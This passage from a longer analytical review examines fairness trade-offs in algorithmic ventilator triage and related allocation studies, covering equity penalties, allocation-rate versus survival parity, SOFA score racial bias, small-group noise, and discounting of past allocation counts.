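*Optimizing Health Coverage in Ethiopia* (2025) found a similar pattern in planning new health posts. Proportional rules for distributing the posts reduced coverage compared with an unrestricted plan, but by a smaller factor as the budget grew. The study measured how many people were within reach of a health post, not how many lives were saved.

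*Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) presents a theoretical model of a planner who can give ventilators first to the patients who gain most or first to the worst-off. The planner increasingly favours the patients who gain most as ventilators become scarcer or as more of the population is vulnerable. In a severe crisis there are too few ventilators even for the worst-off patients, so some of them go without under either policy, and putting them first doesn't improve the worst outcome.

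That reasoning applies to individuals, but a hospital can equalise the rates of two large groups at almost any level of supply. A severe shortage therefore increases the number of deaths that group equity causes without making group equity pointless.

### The Pareto frontier

An allocation is on the Pareto frontier if no available alternative does better on one goal without doing worse on the other. With the 30-point difference, the frontier has four points, from 8–2 to 5–5. The 9–1 split is not on the frontier because 7–3 saves the same number of lives with more equal rates, and neither is 4–6, because 6–4 has the same DPR and saves more lives.

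Reasonable people could choose any of the four points, but they need to see all four to decide. A committee that saw only the result for 5–5 would know that parity saves 6.50 lives, but not that the hospital could raise the DPR from 25% to 43% while saving only 0.05 fewer lives, or that the last swap accounts for more than half of the lives lost by moving to parity.

In Li and colleagues' test, raising λ to 1,000 made the groups' rates more equal without lowering survival, so the smaller weights are not really on the frontier. The choice between lives and equity begins at about 1,000, the weight used for all the main results. Those results therefore don't show how many lives a hospital would lose by closing the remaining gap.

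Trying many weights can also miss good compromises. Suppose three policies save 100, 97 and 96 lives, with gaps between the groups of 20, 10 and 0 percentage points. All three are on the frontier, but the policy that saves 97 lives never scores highest, whatever weight the designer puts on each point of the gap. The policy that saves 100 lives wins when the weight is low, and the one that saves 96 wins when it is high.

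Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* that people find it hard to say in advance how much performance they would give up for fairness. Their framework treats performance and fairness as separate objectives and learns a set of policies with different trade-offs. Decision-makers see what each policy achieves before picking one. They tested the framework in simulations of job hiring, where performance means building a strong team, and credit-card fraud detection, where it means catching fraudulent payments. Cimpean and colleagues report fairer policies with only a minor loss of performance.

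A hospital could build such a menu for ventilators without much computing. Li and colleagues trained each network in under half an hour, so ten equity weights at one capacity would take less than five hours on a single graphics processor. Covering all 85 capacities would take up to 18 days. Making the menu precise would be harder. If chance can move a comparison by 17 lives, a policy that appears to save ten more lives than another may actually save fewer, so the committee would also need to see that uncertainty.

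### Levelling down

Philosophers call it levelling down when equality is achieved by making the better-off worse off without helping anyone. A penalty on shares or rates can reward this. With the 30-point difference, the hospital could treat two patients in each group and leave six ventilators idle. The rates would be equal, the DPR would be 100% and the KL divergence would be zero. This allocation would save 2.90 lives, compared with 6.50 for parity with every ventilator in use.

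If the reward also counts lives, the hospital has no reason to leave ventilators idle while untreated patients from group B are waiting, because treating them would save more lives and still keep the rates equal. But when only patients from group A need a ventilator, treating them widens the gap, and if λ is large enough, the hospital gets a higher reward for letting them die.

Li and colleagues' formal constraint would allow a ventilator to sit idle while a patient needs it, since it only requires that the number in use not exceed capacity. But the published algorithm gives out every free machine, even to patients whose estimated benefit is negative. The equity penalty can therefore change who gets a ventilator that morning, but it can't keep one from being used when someone needs it. The training targets apply the same rule to the next day's allocation, so the network learns the value of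 today's choice on the assumption that the hospital will not hold machines back tomorrow.

Ventilators can all be in use without going to the patients who would benefit. At λ = 1,000,000, Li and colleagues' network kept its ventilators full, but survival had little influence on who received them. Cimpean and colleagues describe a similar risk in hiring, where a firm could meet a parity target by hiring underqualified women and later cite their performance as a reason to prefer men. In both cases, the rates look fair but the rule does little for the people it was supposed to help.

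Equal treatment rates never require leaving machines idle. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, prove that a separate cut-off for each group, with a lottery for patients exactly at the cut-off, can treat any chosen fraction of every group. If ten ventilators must serve 11 patients in group A and ten in group B, equal rates would require 5.24 machines for A and 4.76 for B. The hospital can treat five patients from A and four from B, then assign the tenth machine by a lottery that group B wins 76% of the time. This makes the expected rates equal, though the actual rates will still differ slightly.

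### When one group is harder to assess

So far the hospital has known every patient's survival gain. Bachmat and Livni Navon study what happens when it knows much more about one group than another, for example because one group has better medical records. They count true positives, meaning people who receive the resource and turn out to have needed it. They define the price of fairness as the highest possible count without a fairness rule divided by the highest possible count with one.

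Suppose a treatment has ten places and there are two groups of 1,000 people. Ten people in each group would benefit. Doctors can identify those ten in group A, but they can't tell people apart in group B, so each person there has a 1% chance of benefiting.

| Rule | Places for A | Places for B | Expected successes | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most successes | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Equal allocation rates | 5 | 5 | 5.05 | 2 |
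| Equal opportunity | 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 50 |

Equal opportunity means that people who would benefit have the same chance of treatment in both groups. Since nearly every place in group B goes to someone who would not benefit, the rule has to give B almost all the places, which leaves people who would benefit in either group with the same low chance of treatment. Max-min fairness, which maximizes the number of successes in the worse-served group, gives the same result. If each group had 10,000 people instead of 1,000, still with ten who would benefit, the allocation with the most successes would have about 500 times as many as either rule achieves. This ratio has no upper limit.

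Equal allocation rates, the target in the ventilator system, can't cause such a large loss of life. With two groups of equal size, equal rates take away at most half of the better-served group's places. If the hospital keeps that group's best candidates, it keeps at least half of the successes there, and the other group loses nothing, so the total loss is never more than half. The guarantee is much weaker when the group with the most to gain is small, since a group with 5% of the patients might get only 5% of the places.

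Bachmat and Livni Navon propose two other rules that limit how many successes are lost. Proportional fairness maximises the average logarithm of the groups' success rates, weighted by group size. The other rule compares each group's successes with the number it could have achieved with all the places. In this example, both rules give each group five places. With two groups of equal size and accurate predictions, both always achieve at least half of the possible successes.

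They also show that the proportional-fairness score equals the logarithm of total successes minus a KL divergence between the groups' sizes and their shares of the successes. This looks much like the ventilator reward, but because of the logarithm, reducing the divergence by 0.01 is worth about 1% of the successes in a hospital of any size. Li and colleagues' λ instead makes that reduction worth a fixed number of lives a day.

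### What other studies count

Tang and colleagues evaluated their method for allocating housing on records of 63,764 people in Los Angeles, training it on people assessed from 2015 to 2017 and testing it on those assessed in 2018 and 2019. A good outcome meant no recorded contact with shelters or street outreach for two years. Under the actual allocation, 59.46% of people had a good outcome. The estimated share was 62.53% under their policy without fairness rules and 62.51% under a version that gave housing to people in minority groups at least as often as to White people.

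They estimate that the policy without fairness rules would help about 500 more people a year than the actual allocation, which makes the difference of 0.02 points about three people. That is far smaller than the likely error, because nobody can observe how someone would have done with different housing, so the outcomes come from a statistical model. The loss was also bound to be small, because the policy without fairness rules was already close to the target and there was housing for fewer than a quarter of the people. Requiring minority groups to do at least as well as White people did not measurably reduce the benefit, since the policy without fairness rules already met that requirement.

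In *Scaling the Queue*, Aldridge, Donat and colleagues (2026) trained reinforcement-learning systems to sort New York complaints about boilers, heating, scaffolding and other building hazards. Their equity term penalises differences between richer and poorer neighbourhoods in how often the system correctly escalates a problem. Getting close to parity reduced throughput by about 4–7%. They note that this agrees with Liu and Garg's analysis of city inspections, which found that equity reduced efficiency only slightly and that inefficient policies tended to be unfair too.

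Throughput is the number of complaints the system processes, so a 5% loss could be harmless or deadly depending on which complaints wait longer. The measure of equity is also questionable. Richer neighbourhoods report problems more readily, so Aldridge and colleagues want to compare escalations with true hazards. As printed, their formula estimates hazards by dividing the number of complaints by the share that are not repeats. If 50 of 100 complaints are repeats, it estimates 200 hazards, and if only ten are, it estimates 111. Frequent repeats suggest that residents report readily, so the formula raises the estimate where it should lower it. The paper elsewhere lists this correction as future work, so it may not have affected the 4–7%.

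In *Learning Potentials for Dynamic Matching and Application to Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) come closer to counting lives by measuring life-years gained. This is a patient's predicted survival with a transplant minus their predicted survival on the waiting list. In a simulation based on American records from April to December 2019, the current rules gained 1,422 life-years a month, a proposed points system gained 2,354, and their best learned policy gained 3,302.

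Zilberstein and colleagues added no equity term, so their results don't show how one would change the number of deaths. They only compared outcomes by blood type afterwards. Patients with type O had the fewest transplants and the highest risk of death under every policy, partly because they can receive only type O hearts. The points system reduced deaths most among type AB patients, while death rates for types A and B rose. They conclude that a policy with high total benefit does not guarantee fair outcomes.

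| Study | What it counts | Equality required | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Survivors | Equal ventilator rates by race and ethnicity | None detected at λ = 1,000 |
| Tang and colleagues | People with no recorded return to homelessness | Housing rates for minority groups at least as high as for White people | 0.02 percentage points |
| Aldridge and colleagues | Complaints processed | Near-equal escalation rates by neighbourhood income | 4–7% |
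| Zilberstein and colleagues | Predicted life-years | None | Not estimated |

The heart study shows how much the baseline matters. An equity rule that reduced the best policy's benefit by 5% would lose 165 life-years a month compared with that policy, but would still gain more than twice as many life-years as the current rules. The comparison with the current rules may overstate the learned policy's advantage, because the policy is scored with the same survival predictions it uses to allocate hearts, and because the simulation assumes that transplant centres accept every heart they are offered.

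## Which quantity should be equal across groups?

The ventilator system equalises the share of each group's requests that the hospital meets. A hospital could instead equalise survival rates, treatment rates among patients who stand to benefit, or time on the machine. Narrowing the gap on one measure can widen it on another, so the choice of measure affects which group gets more ventilators.

### What the counts could track

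The counts *n* and *m* are enough to compare allocation rates across groups. Equalizing other quantities requires other counts, some of which a hospital cannot keep during a shortage.

| Quantity | Calculation for each group | When the hospital knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation rate | Patients ventilated ÷ patients who needed a ventilator | The same day |
| Survivors per request | Patients who left alive ÷ patients who needed a ventilator | Days or weeks later |
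| Treatment relative to benefit | Patients saved by a ventilator ÷ patients a ventilator would have saved | Never exactly, because nobody sees how untreated patients would have done with one |
| Machine time | Days of ventilation ÷ patients who needed a ventilator | As the days pass |

A researcher's terminology does not always make clear which quantity they mean. Chen and Marrero (2024), in *A Survey on Optimization and Machine Learning-Based Fair Decision Making in Healthcare*, define demographic parity as equal expected reward for each group. If the reward is survival, this requires the same number of survivors per request in each group, whereas Li and colleagues measure whether allocation rates are equal.

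### Opposite corrections

Suppose 100 patients in each of two groups need a ventilator, and the hospital has 130. With a ventilator, every patient in group A has a 90% chance of surviving and every patient in group B has a 60% chance. Without one, nobody survives. The hospital ventilates 60 patients from A and 70 from B.

| Allocation | Ventilated, A | Ventilated, B | Survivors, A | Survivors, B | All survivors |
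|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 60 | 70 | 54 | 42 | 96 |
| Equal allocation rates | 65 | 65 | 58.5 | 39 | 97.5 |
| Equal survivors per request | 52 | 78 | 46.8 | 46.8 | 93.6 |

Group A receives ventilators at a lower rate than group B, but more of its patients survive. The hospital would have to move five ventilators from B to A to equalise allocation rates, whereas to equalise survival it would have to move eight from A to B, where each ventilator saves fewer lives.

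The case for equalising survival is that patients want to live, not just to be ventilated. Group B's poorer prospects might also come from years of worse medical care, which the hospital could try to make up for. But moving ventilators is an inefficient way to do that, since each one moved from A to B saves 0.6 lives instead of 0.9.

The same conflict appears in Herington and colleagues' Rochester simulation, with one ventilator for every two patients. The table shows results for their youngest-first rule. Survivors per request are approximate, calculated from each group's survival without a shortage and the number of lives the rule added. Age-adjusted survival estimates how the groups would compare if they had the same mix of ages.

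| Measure under youngest first | Black | Hispanic | White | Group furthest behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation rate | 59.8% | 64.8% | 46.6% | White |
| Survivors per request | About 48% | About 55% | About 36% | White |
| Age-adjusted survival | 68.2% | 73.7% | 71.1% | Black |

Equalising allocation rates here would move ventilators from Black to White patients, while equalising age-adjusted survival would move them from White to Black patients. But the three-point gap in age-adjusted survival could be due to chance. Even with no shortage, the estimates for Black and White patients had overlapping margins of error.

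Equalising survivors per request could also favour different groups in different hospitals. In Rochester, when everyone had a ventilator, 82% of Hispanic patients and 71% of White patients survived. In Li and colleagues' Northwestern data, the figures were 72% and 75%. Compared with a lottery, equalising survivors per request would therefore shift ventilators from Hispanic to White patients in Rochester, and the reverse at Northwestern.

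Herington and colleagues also compare how many lives each rule saves in each group. Compared with a lottery, New York's rule saved 11 to 16 more lives per 1,000 patients in all three groups, while youngest first saved 102 more among Black patients, 144 more among Hispanic patients and 4 more among White patients. They describe choosing New York's rule for its equality as levelling down, which is not quite right because White patients do better under that rule, by about nine lives per 1,000.

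### Treating people who would benefit

One way to account for groups' different chances of survival is to divide a group's survivors by the number who would have survived with enough ventilators. In the example with 130 machines, this gives 54/90, or 60%, for group A and 42/60, or 70%, for group B. These percentages equal the allocation rates because the patients within each group are identical.

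When patients differ, the ratio is the chance that a patient whom a ventilator would save gets one, so equalising it across groups gives Bachmat and Livni Navon's equal opportunity. A researcher can calculate it in a simulation like Li and colleagues', where the records include every patient's outcome on a ventilator. In a real shortage, a hospital would have to add up predicted chances of survival instead.

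The errors in those predictions can differ by race. Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, studied 111,885 intensive-care stays at 118 American hospitals. Black and White patients had the same median SOFA score, and New York's bands would have given top priority to 82.5% of Black patients and 83.0% of White patients. But within that band, 4.0% of Black patients died, compared with 5.1% of White patients. The score therefore overstated how sick Black patients were, even though it gave the two groups almost equal access.

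Part of the reason is creatinine, a substance in the blood that SOFA uses to measure kidney function. Black patients have higher creatinine on average than White patients with the same kidney function. Age is another part of the reason, because the Black patients were about eight years younger. When Miller and colleagues adjusted for age, other illnesses and diagnosis, the difference in deaths at the same score shrank but did not disappear.

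Ashana and colleagues (2021) found a similar bias in 113,158 patients with sepsis or acute respiratory failure at 27 hospitals. According to Penn LDI's *Racial Bias in Mortality Prediction Scores*, SOFA predicted too many deaths among Black patients and too few among White patients. In a simple simulation, this wrongly kept 9% of all Black patients out of the highest-priority category. *What Should Be Roles of Federal Clinician Governors in Motivating Equity* (Mikell, Savage Hoggard and Schmidt, 2023) adds that when the researchers moved Black patients up from the middle category, their death rate was similar to that of White patients. Leaving creatinine out of the score reduced the bias.

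*Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* found that SOFA and two other scores predicted too many deaths in every group. The error was especially large for Black and Hispanic patients, and this difference between groups affects how patients are ranked. The scores were more accurate for the sickest patients, so the bias matters most among those with mild or moderate organ failure, who make up most of the top band.

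These studies all measure deaths among patients who received ordinary care, not how much a ventilator helps. Only 36% of the stays in Miller and colleagues' data involved a ventilator. A low death rate might mean that the patients would gain a lot from a ventilator or that many would survive without one.

Biased predictions distort the counts less than the ranking. If a hospital underestimates every Black patient's chance of survival by a tenth, the predicted number of survivors falls by a tenth both among treated Black patients and among all Black patients, so the ratio stays the same. The ranking would still place Black patients too low, and the ratio would show that they were receiving too little treatment. The counts could then help correct a biased score, provided the error was about the same for treated and untreated patients.

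Allocating by predicted benefit can produce large gaps between groups in allocation rates. In *Paired Recipient-based Evaluation of Survival Prediction for Deceased Donor Kidney Transplants*, Matsuura, Nemati and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of patients who had received kidneys from the same donor. They used five models to predict whose kidney would last longer and treated that patient as the one chosen. The models were right about 60% of the time, and the chosen patients' kidneys lasted about two years longer than they would have under random selection. The models chose Black patients 30–32% of the time and Asian patients 63–75% of the time, compared with 50% for each group under parity.

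Even 30% understates the gap, because when both patients in a pair are Black, the model always chooses one of them. If patients had been paired without regard to race, Black patients would have been chosen only about 17% of the time when the other patient was not Black. Matsuura and colleagues judge the models by demographic parity because it is easy to understand, has a natural baseline of 50% and directly shows unequal access. A rule based on predicted benefit would accept the gap if the predictions were right. Even then, how long a kidney lasts is only part of the benefit, which also depends on how the patient would have done on dialysis.

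### The same protocol in different hospitals

Whichever measure a hospital chooses, it cannot assume that the same group will fare worse everywhere. Simulations of similar protocols by Bhavani et al. and Herington et al. found gaps in opposite directions.

| | Chicago area | Rochester |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 998, all with COVID | 3,707, 34% with COVID |
| Mean SOFA score: Black, Hispanic, White | 9.2, 7.5, 7.5 | 3.5, 3.1, 3.7 |
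| Mean age: Black, Hispanic, White | 62, 56, 67 | 56, 53, 64 |
| More ventilators under New York's bands | White patients | Black and Hispanic patients, by about one point or less |
| More ventilators under youngest first | Hispanic patients | Black and Hispanic patients |

In the Chicago data, Black patients had higher SOFA scores, and 21% of them had a severe comorbidity, compared with 9% of Hispanic and White patients. They were less likely to get a ventilator under both the SOFA and multiprinciple protocols. Under both, 29% of Black patients survived, compared with 33% of all patients under SOFA and 34% under multiprinciple. A lottery produced no significant difference in survival between groups, so in that population equal access would have led to roughly equal survival.

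In Rochester, Black and Hispanic patients had slightly lower SOFA scores than White patients and were much younger. Each row of the next table gives the percentage of patients who received a ventilator. The numbers come from the original tables. *Correction* (Herington, Shand and colleagues, 2024) replaced four graphs but left those tables unchanged.

| Protocol, Rochester | Black | Hispanic | White |
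|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 50.1% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| New York's three SOFA bands | 50.4% | 51.1% | 50.0% |
| Maryland's SOFA bands and comorbidity | 50.8% | 51.1% | 50.0% |
| SOFA without bands | 51.8% | 55.2% | 49.7% |
| Youngest first | 59.8% | 64.8% | 46.6% |

New York's rule looks fair in Rochester mainly because most pairs tie and go to a lottery. Without its SOFA bands, small differences in SOFA decide more cases, and both lives saved and the gap between groups increase. Ties were less common in the Chicago data. Bhavani and colleagues report a lottery for 18% of pairs, but with three bands at least a third of random pairs must tie. They may have divided ties by the number of patients instead of the number of pairs, in which case 36% of pairs tied.

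COVID can't fully explain the different results, because SOFA also favoured White patients over Black patients at Northwestern, where few patients had COVID. Herington and colleagues suspect that the results differ because the hospitals see different patients. Rochester has two major hospital systems, and Black and Hispanic patients in worse health may have gone to the one that wasn't studied. The two studies also recorded SOFA at different times. Bhavani and colleagues used the highest score in the first day of intensive care, while Herington and colleagues used data from the day before ventilation.

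Findings from other studies are also mixed. *Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation* found no significant link between race or ethnicity and priority among 1,127 patients at two hospitals. In a Boston study, *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization*, Black patients were about twice as likely as others to be in the lowest-priority group, according to *Twice as many Black COVID patients deemed lowest priority in ICU triage*, from the infectious-disease news service CIDRAP. The Boston study warns that its sample was small. It estimated significantly more excess deaths among Black patients at some treatment cut-offs but not at others.

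Mikell and colleagues concluded in 2023 that SOFA puts Black patients into lower priority groups. This is true of the Chicago and Boston patients, but not in general. A fixed bonus for Black patients, based on the Chicago results, would have widened the gap in Rochester. Counting past allocations by group would let a system respond to the gap in its own hospital, whichever group was behind.

### Patients or machine days

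Two groups can have equal allocation rates but receive different amounts of time on ventilators. In Li and colleagues' data, the average stay was 4.3 days for White patients and 6.5 days for Hispanic patients. At those averages, a hospital that met 80% of requests from both groups would provide 344 days of ventilation per 100 requests from White patients and 520 days per 100 requests from Hispanic patients.

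To equalise machine time per request while still treating 80% of White patients, the hospital would have to lower the treatment rate for Hispanic patients to 53%. That would penalise them for needing longer treatment. Nobody benefits from needing a ventilator for longer, so machine time is better as a measure of resource use than of fairness.

A fairer comparison would divide the days a group received by the days it needed. Suppose a group has ten patients who each need a ventilator for 2 days and ten who each need one for 11 days. If the hospital treats all ten short-stay patients and six of the long-stay patients, it meets 80% of requests but provides only 86 of the 130 days needed, or 66%. The allocation rate alone would not show that all four refused patients needed long stays.

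Li and colleagues' network saves lives partly by favouring patients who need short stays. The published results do not break down machine time by group, so Hispanic patients who needed long stays may have done worse than their 81% allocation rate suggests.

A hospital could not calculate this ratio exactly during a shortage, because it would not know how long the patients it refused would have needed a ventilator. Even the number of days already used can be uncertain. Walsh and colleagues filled in 522 of 24,138 ventilator days, or about 2%, because of gaps in the records.

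### People who never become a request

The allocation rate depends on who counts as needing a ventilator. Li and colleagues include only patients whose doctors had already prescribed one, so the rate doesn't reflect any unequal treatment before the prescription.

Suppose 100 people in each of two groups have respiratory failure. Ninety from group A reach intensive care and have a doctor request a ventilator, but only 60 from group B do. The hospital meets 80% of the requests for each group, so 72 people from A and 48 from B get ventilators. Among patients with requests, the DPR is 100%. Among everyone with respiratory failure, the rates are 72% and 48%, so the DPR is 67%.

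With the same 120 ventilators, the hospital could treat 60 people from each group. It would meet every request from B but only two thirds of those from A. Patients in A would lose ventilators because of barriers that kept people in B from reaching the hospital, and those ventilators would go to people in B who had overcome the barriers.

The narrower denominator can also make a group's rate improve for bad reasons. If doctors stopped requesting ventilators for the 12 patients in B whom the hospital would have refused, the group's rate would rise from 80% to 100% even though no more patients would be treated.

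Walsh and colleagues list poor access to health services, lack of transport and distrust of the health system among the barriers to reaching care. But a group can also make fewer requests without being treated unfairly, because some patients choose to limit their treatment. In Miller and colleagues' data, 9.7% of White patients and 5.6% of Black patients had a do-not-resuscitate order or some other limit on treatment. Counting everyone with respiratory failure would treat some of these patients' own decisions as failures of access.

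Using each group's share of the general population would not solve the problem, because groups can differ in how often they get sick. Chen and Marrero object to demographic parity in vaccination for this reason, arguing that if people of colour are more vulnerable to a disease, they should benefit more from the vaccine programme. A hospital could keep separate tallies of patients with respiratory failure and of ventilator requests. Comparing them would show where a gap began, even if the triage system could correct only the part that arose after the requests.

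The hospital must also decide whether someone who comes off a ventilator and later needs one again has made one request or two. Walsh and colleagues treat the second need as a new request. Herington and colleagues left out 332 admissions with more than one intubation because they could not match the SOFA scores to the first intubation. If such patients are more common in one group, the choice changes that group's rate.

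### Missing, small and overlapping groups

The counts also depend on the categories. Li and colleagues' four groups leave out 775 patients, 366 of them in the test period. The published results do not give a separate rate for these 366, but subtracting the four groups from the total implies that about 77% received a ventilator under the plain network and 79% under the equity network. Being left out of the counts apparently did not hurt them, although their rate was slightly below that of any counted group.

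A fifth count for "other or unknown" patients would include them in the penalty but would treat very different patients as one group. In Rochester, the patients outside the main categories included 157 of unknown race, 16 of more than one race and three who were American Indian or Alaska Native. Miller and colleagues excluded everyone who was not recorded as Black or White. They also had no separate record of Hispanic ethnicity, so "White" means something different in their study than in Li and colleagues'.

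The test period had only 239 Asian patients, about 16 a month, so one more refusal in a month would lower that month's rate by about six points. Even over 15 months, the lottery's average DPR was only 96.89%. Its average group rates ranged from 74.95% to 76.08%, a ratio of 98.5%. The average DPR is lower because the groups with the highest and lowest rates vary by chance from run to run, so even a fair rule would score about 97% here rather than 100%.

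Equal rates by race and by sex can still hide unequal treatment of people who belong to both a particular race and a particular sex. Suppose there are 100 patients in each of these four groups:

| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| White | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Both | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Separate counts for race and sex could show perfect parity even if Black women and White men received ventilators at three quarters the rate of the others. To detect this, the system needs *n* and *m* for each combination of race and sex. With Li and colleagues' four racial and ethnic groups, that means 16 counts instead of eight, and adding three age bands would make it 48.

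The groups would also become much smaller. About 38% of the Asian patients were women, which suggests around 92 in the test period, or one every five days. If each of them independently had a 76% chance of getting a ventilator, the standard deviation of their allocation rate would be 4.5 percentage points over the full 15 months. In a one-month wave with six such patients, the standard deviation would be about 17 points, so a system that tried to equalise rates across every combination would mostly be correcting for chance.

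## What happens to the counts over months or years of use?

The counts of requests and ventilators rise with every patient and never come down. At 12 requests a day, the total passes 4,000 in the first year and 20,000 in the fifth. This matters little during a single wave, but if a hospital left the system running for years, the network would have to act on larger totals than any in its training data, and an old imbalance would still affect who gets a ventilator.

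### Totals outside the training range

A neural network's estimates are reliable only for inputs like those in its training data. If every training run lasts 100 days, the count of requests from White patients ends at about 765, but after three years of real use it would be above 8,000. The network would have to extrapolate, and its errors might favour one group over another.

Dividing every count by 10,000 would put them on the same scale as the other inputs, but the counts would still grow. Longer training runs would cover larger counts, but they would also add many more combinations to learn about.

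In *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, Kumar and Yeoh calculate how fast the number of combinations of totals grows under perfect recall, their term for a memory that keeps everything. They divide each recipient's running total into intervals of equal width. The number of intervals needed for each total grows in proportion to time, so the number of combinations grows as time raised to the power of the number of totals. With the ventilator system's eight counts, a run ten times as long could have 100 million times as many combinations.

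Most of those combinations would never occur, because the groups' counts rise roughly together. A neural network can also generalise from one combination to similar ones. The theorem therefore shows how large a table of Q-values would have to be, but it doesn't prove that a network must fail.

### Letting old days fade

Kumar and Yeoh's remedy is to shrink the old total a little at each step before adding the new amount:

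*Z*ₜ = γₚ*Z*ₜ₋₁ + *u*ₜ

Here *u*ₜ is what a recipient gets at step *t*, *Z*ₜ is the remembered total, and γₚ is a number from 0 to 1. The *p* stands for "past" and distinguishes this discount from the γ that shrinks future rewards. The total includes every step in full when γₚ = 1 and only the current step when γₚ = 0.

An amount received *k* steps ago counts for γₚᵏ of its original size. If no step can add more than *u*_max, the total can never exceed

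*u*_max(1 + γₚ + γₚ² + …) = *u*_max / (1 − γₚ)

however long the system runs. For ventilators, the hospital would discount both *n* and *m* every day. At 12 requests a day and γₚ = 0.99, the discounted number of requests settles at around 1,200, of which about 765 are from White patients and 49 from Asian patients. A training run of a year or so would cover the values that the network would meet ten years later. The discount also stops one ventilator's effect on the equity penalty from shrinking year after year.

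A running average can never exceed the largest daily amount, but updating it requires the number of days it covers. If a group has averaged three ventilators a day and gets six today, its new average is 3.27 if the old one covered ten days and 3.003 if it covered 1,000. The state must therefore also include the elapsed time, which grows without limit. A discounted average avoids this by discounting the number of days too. That number never exceeds 1/(1 − γₚ), and the latest day's share of the average settles at 1 − γₚ instead of falling towards zero.

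The half-life and the effective window help in choosing γₚ. The half-life, ln(½)/ln(γₚ), is the number of steps after which an allocation counts for half as much. The effective window, 1/(1 − γₚ), is the number of steps at full weight that would have the same total weight as the whole discounted history. If the hospital discounts once a day, both are in days.

| γₚ | Half-life | Effective window | Weight on the last 30 days | Chance variation in the Asian rate |
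|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 6.6 days | 10 days | 96% | 14 points |
| 0.95 | 13.5 days | 20 days | 79% | 10 points |
| 0.99 | 69 days | 100 days | 26% | 4 points |
| 0.999 | 693 days | 1,000 days | 3% | 1.4 points |

The last column is the standard deviation of the discounted allocation rate for Asian patients, assuming one such patient arrives about every two days and each has a 76% chance of getting a ventilator. With a ten-day window, the policy would mostly be correcting for random variation. Small groups therefore require a long window, even though a short one makes learning easier.

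Discounting reduces the weight of past allocations gradually, so at γₚ = 0.99 the last 100 days carry only 63% of the weight. A hospital that wanted about 90% of the weight on the last 90 days would need γₚ = 0.975. If the hospital discounted after every request instead of every day, a window of 100 steps would last little more than eight days.

### Ten recipients and two resources

Kumar and Yeoh tested the idea in a simulation with ten recipients. These were individuals present at every step, unlike patient groups, whose members come and go. At each step the program gave one resource each to two recipients. The benefit to each was a random number, between 0 and 1 for eight of the recipients and between 0.8 and 1 for the other two. A program that maximized only total benefit would usually favour those two.

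The reward weighted the change in fairness at 0.9 and total benefit at 0.1. Fairness meant the worst-off recipient's total in one set of runs and Nash welfare in another. Kumar and Yeoh compared perfect recall, no memory, and discounts of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, on runs of 100 to 10,000 steps, and repeated every combination ten times. They scored all the programs on the true, undiscounted totals, so the discounted memories had no advantage in the scoring.

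Without memory, the program settled on the two advantaged recipients. With perfect recall, it shared the resources well in runs of up to about 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps it was no fairer than the program without memory. The discounted memories worked at every run length. A discount of 0.999, with a window of 1,000 steps, gave results close to those of perfect recall in runs of up to about 1,000 steps and much better results in longer runs.

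The best discount depended on the measure of fairness. A value of 0.9 was enough for Nash welfare, which changes whenever anyone receives something. The program needed 0.99 when fairness was measured by the worst-off recipient's total, which changes only when that recipient receives something.

Perfect recall had much less practice with long runs. Every program trained for a million steps, which is 10,000 runs of 100 steps but only 100 runs of 10,000. Perfect recall's totals from late in a long run therefore came up only 100 times in training, whereas a discounted total reaches its usual range early and stays there. Some of the weaker programs were still improving when training stopped, and Kumar and Yeoh accept that perfect recall might catch up with enough training. The experiment shows only that it learns more slowly.

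The reward itself may partly explain the result in the Nash welfare runs. Kumar and Yeoh used the sum of the logarithms of the recipients' totals, so one more unit adds about 0.1 when a recipient's total is 10 but only 0.001 when it is 1,000. The reward for total benefit did not shrink, so late in a long run it could outweigh fairness. This can't explain the whole result, because perfect recall also failed when the fairness reward was based on the worst-off recipient's total, where one more unit is worth the same at any size.

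How soon a hospital would have this trouble depends on its cause. If the cause is the number of steps, a system that allocates once a day would take 16 months to reach 500 steps and 27 years to reach 10,000. If the cause is the size of the totals, the trouble would come much sooner. The simulation allocated 1,000 resources in 500 steps and 20,000 in 10,000 steps. A hospital with 12 requests a day receives 1,000 requests in 12 weeks and 20,000 in four and a half years.

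### A bad wave one year ago

Suppose two groups each make six ventilator requests a day. During a 60-day wave that ended a year ago, the hospital met 80% of requests from group A and 60% from group B, so group A received 288 ventilators and group B 216, a difference of 72. Since then, the hospital has met 70% of requests from both groups. The policy's decisions today would depend on how it counts these past allocations.

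| Record | What remains of the wave | Today's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Full totals | Rates of 71.4% and 68.6%, a gap of 72 ventilators | Favour group B |
| Discounted, γₚ = 0.999 | A gap of 49 ventilators | Favour group B |
| Discounted, γₚ = 0.99 | A gap of 1.4 ventilators | Treat the groups almost alike |
| Moving window of 100 days | Nothing | Treat the groups alike |
| Reset every January | Nothing | Treat the groups alike |
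| Reset only when the groups are level | A gap of 72 ventilators | Favour group B |
| Differences only | Group A 36 ahead of the average, group B 36 behind | Favour group B |
| Rates only | Rates of 71.4% and 68.6% | Favour group B, by an unknown amount |

With full totals, the hospital could close the gap by reversing the old rates for 60 days, giving ventilators to 60% of patients in group A and 80% in group B. About 36 patients from group A would then go without ventilators they would have received at equal rates. With Li and colleagues' equity weight, the counts from the year-old wave could outweigh a difference of about 11 percentage points in the chance of survival. A patient from group B with a 60% chance could therefore get a ventilator ahead of a patient from group A with a 70% chance.

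A moving window needs far more storage than a discount because the system has to keep each day's counts until it subtracts them. Eight counts over 100 days require 800 stored numbers. The window also gives each day full weight until that day drops out, then none. In this example, the gap stays at 72 ventilators for about 40 days after the wave and then shrinks by 1.2 a day, even if the hospital does nothing to correct it.

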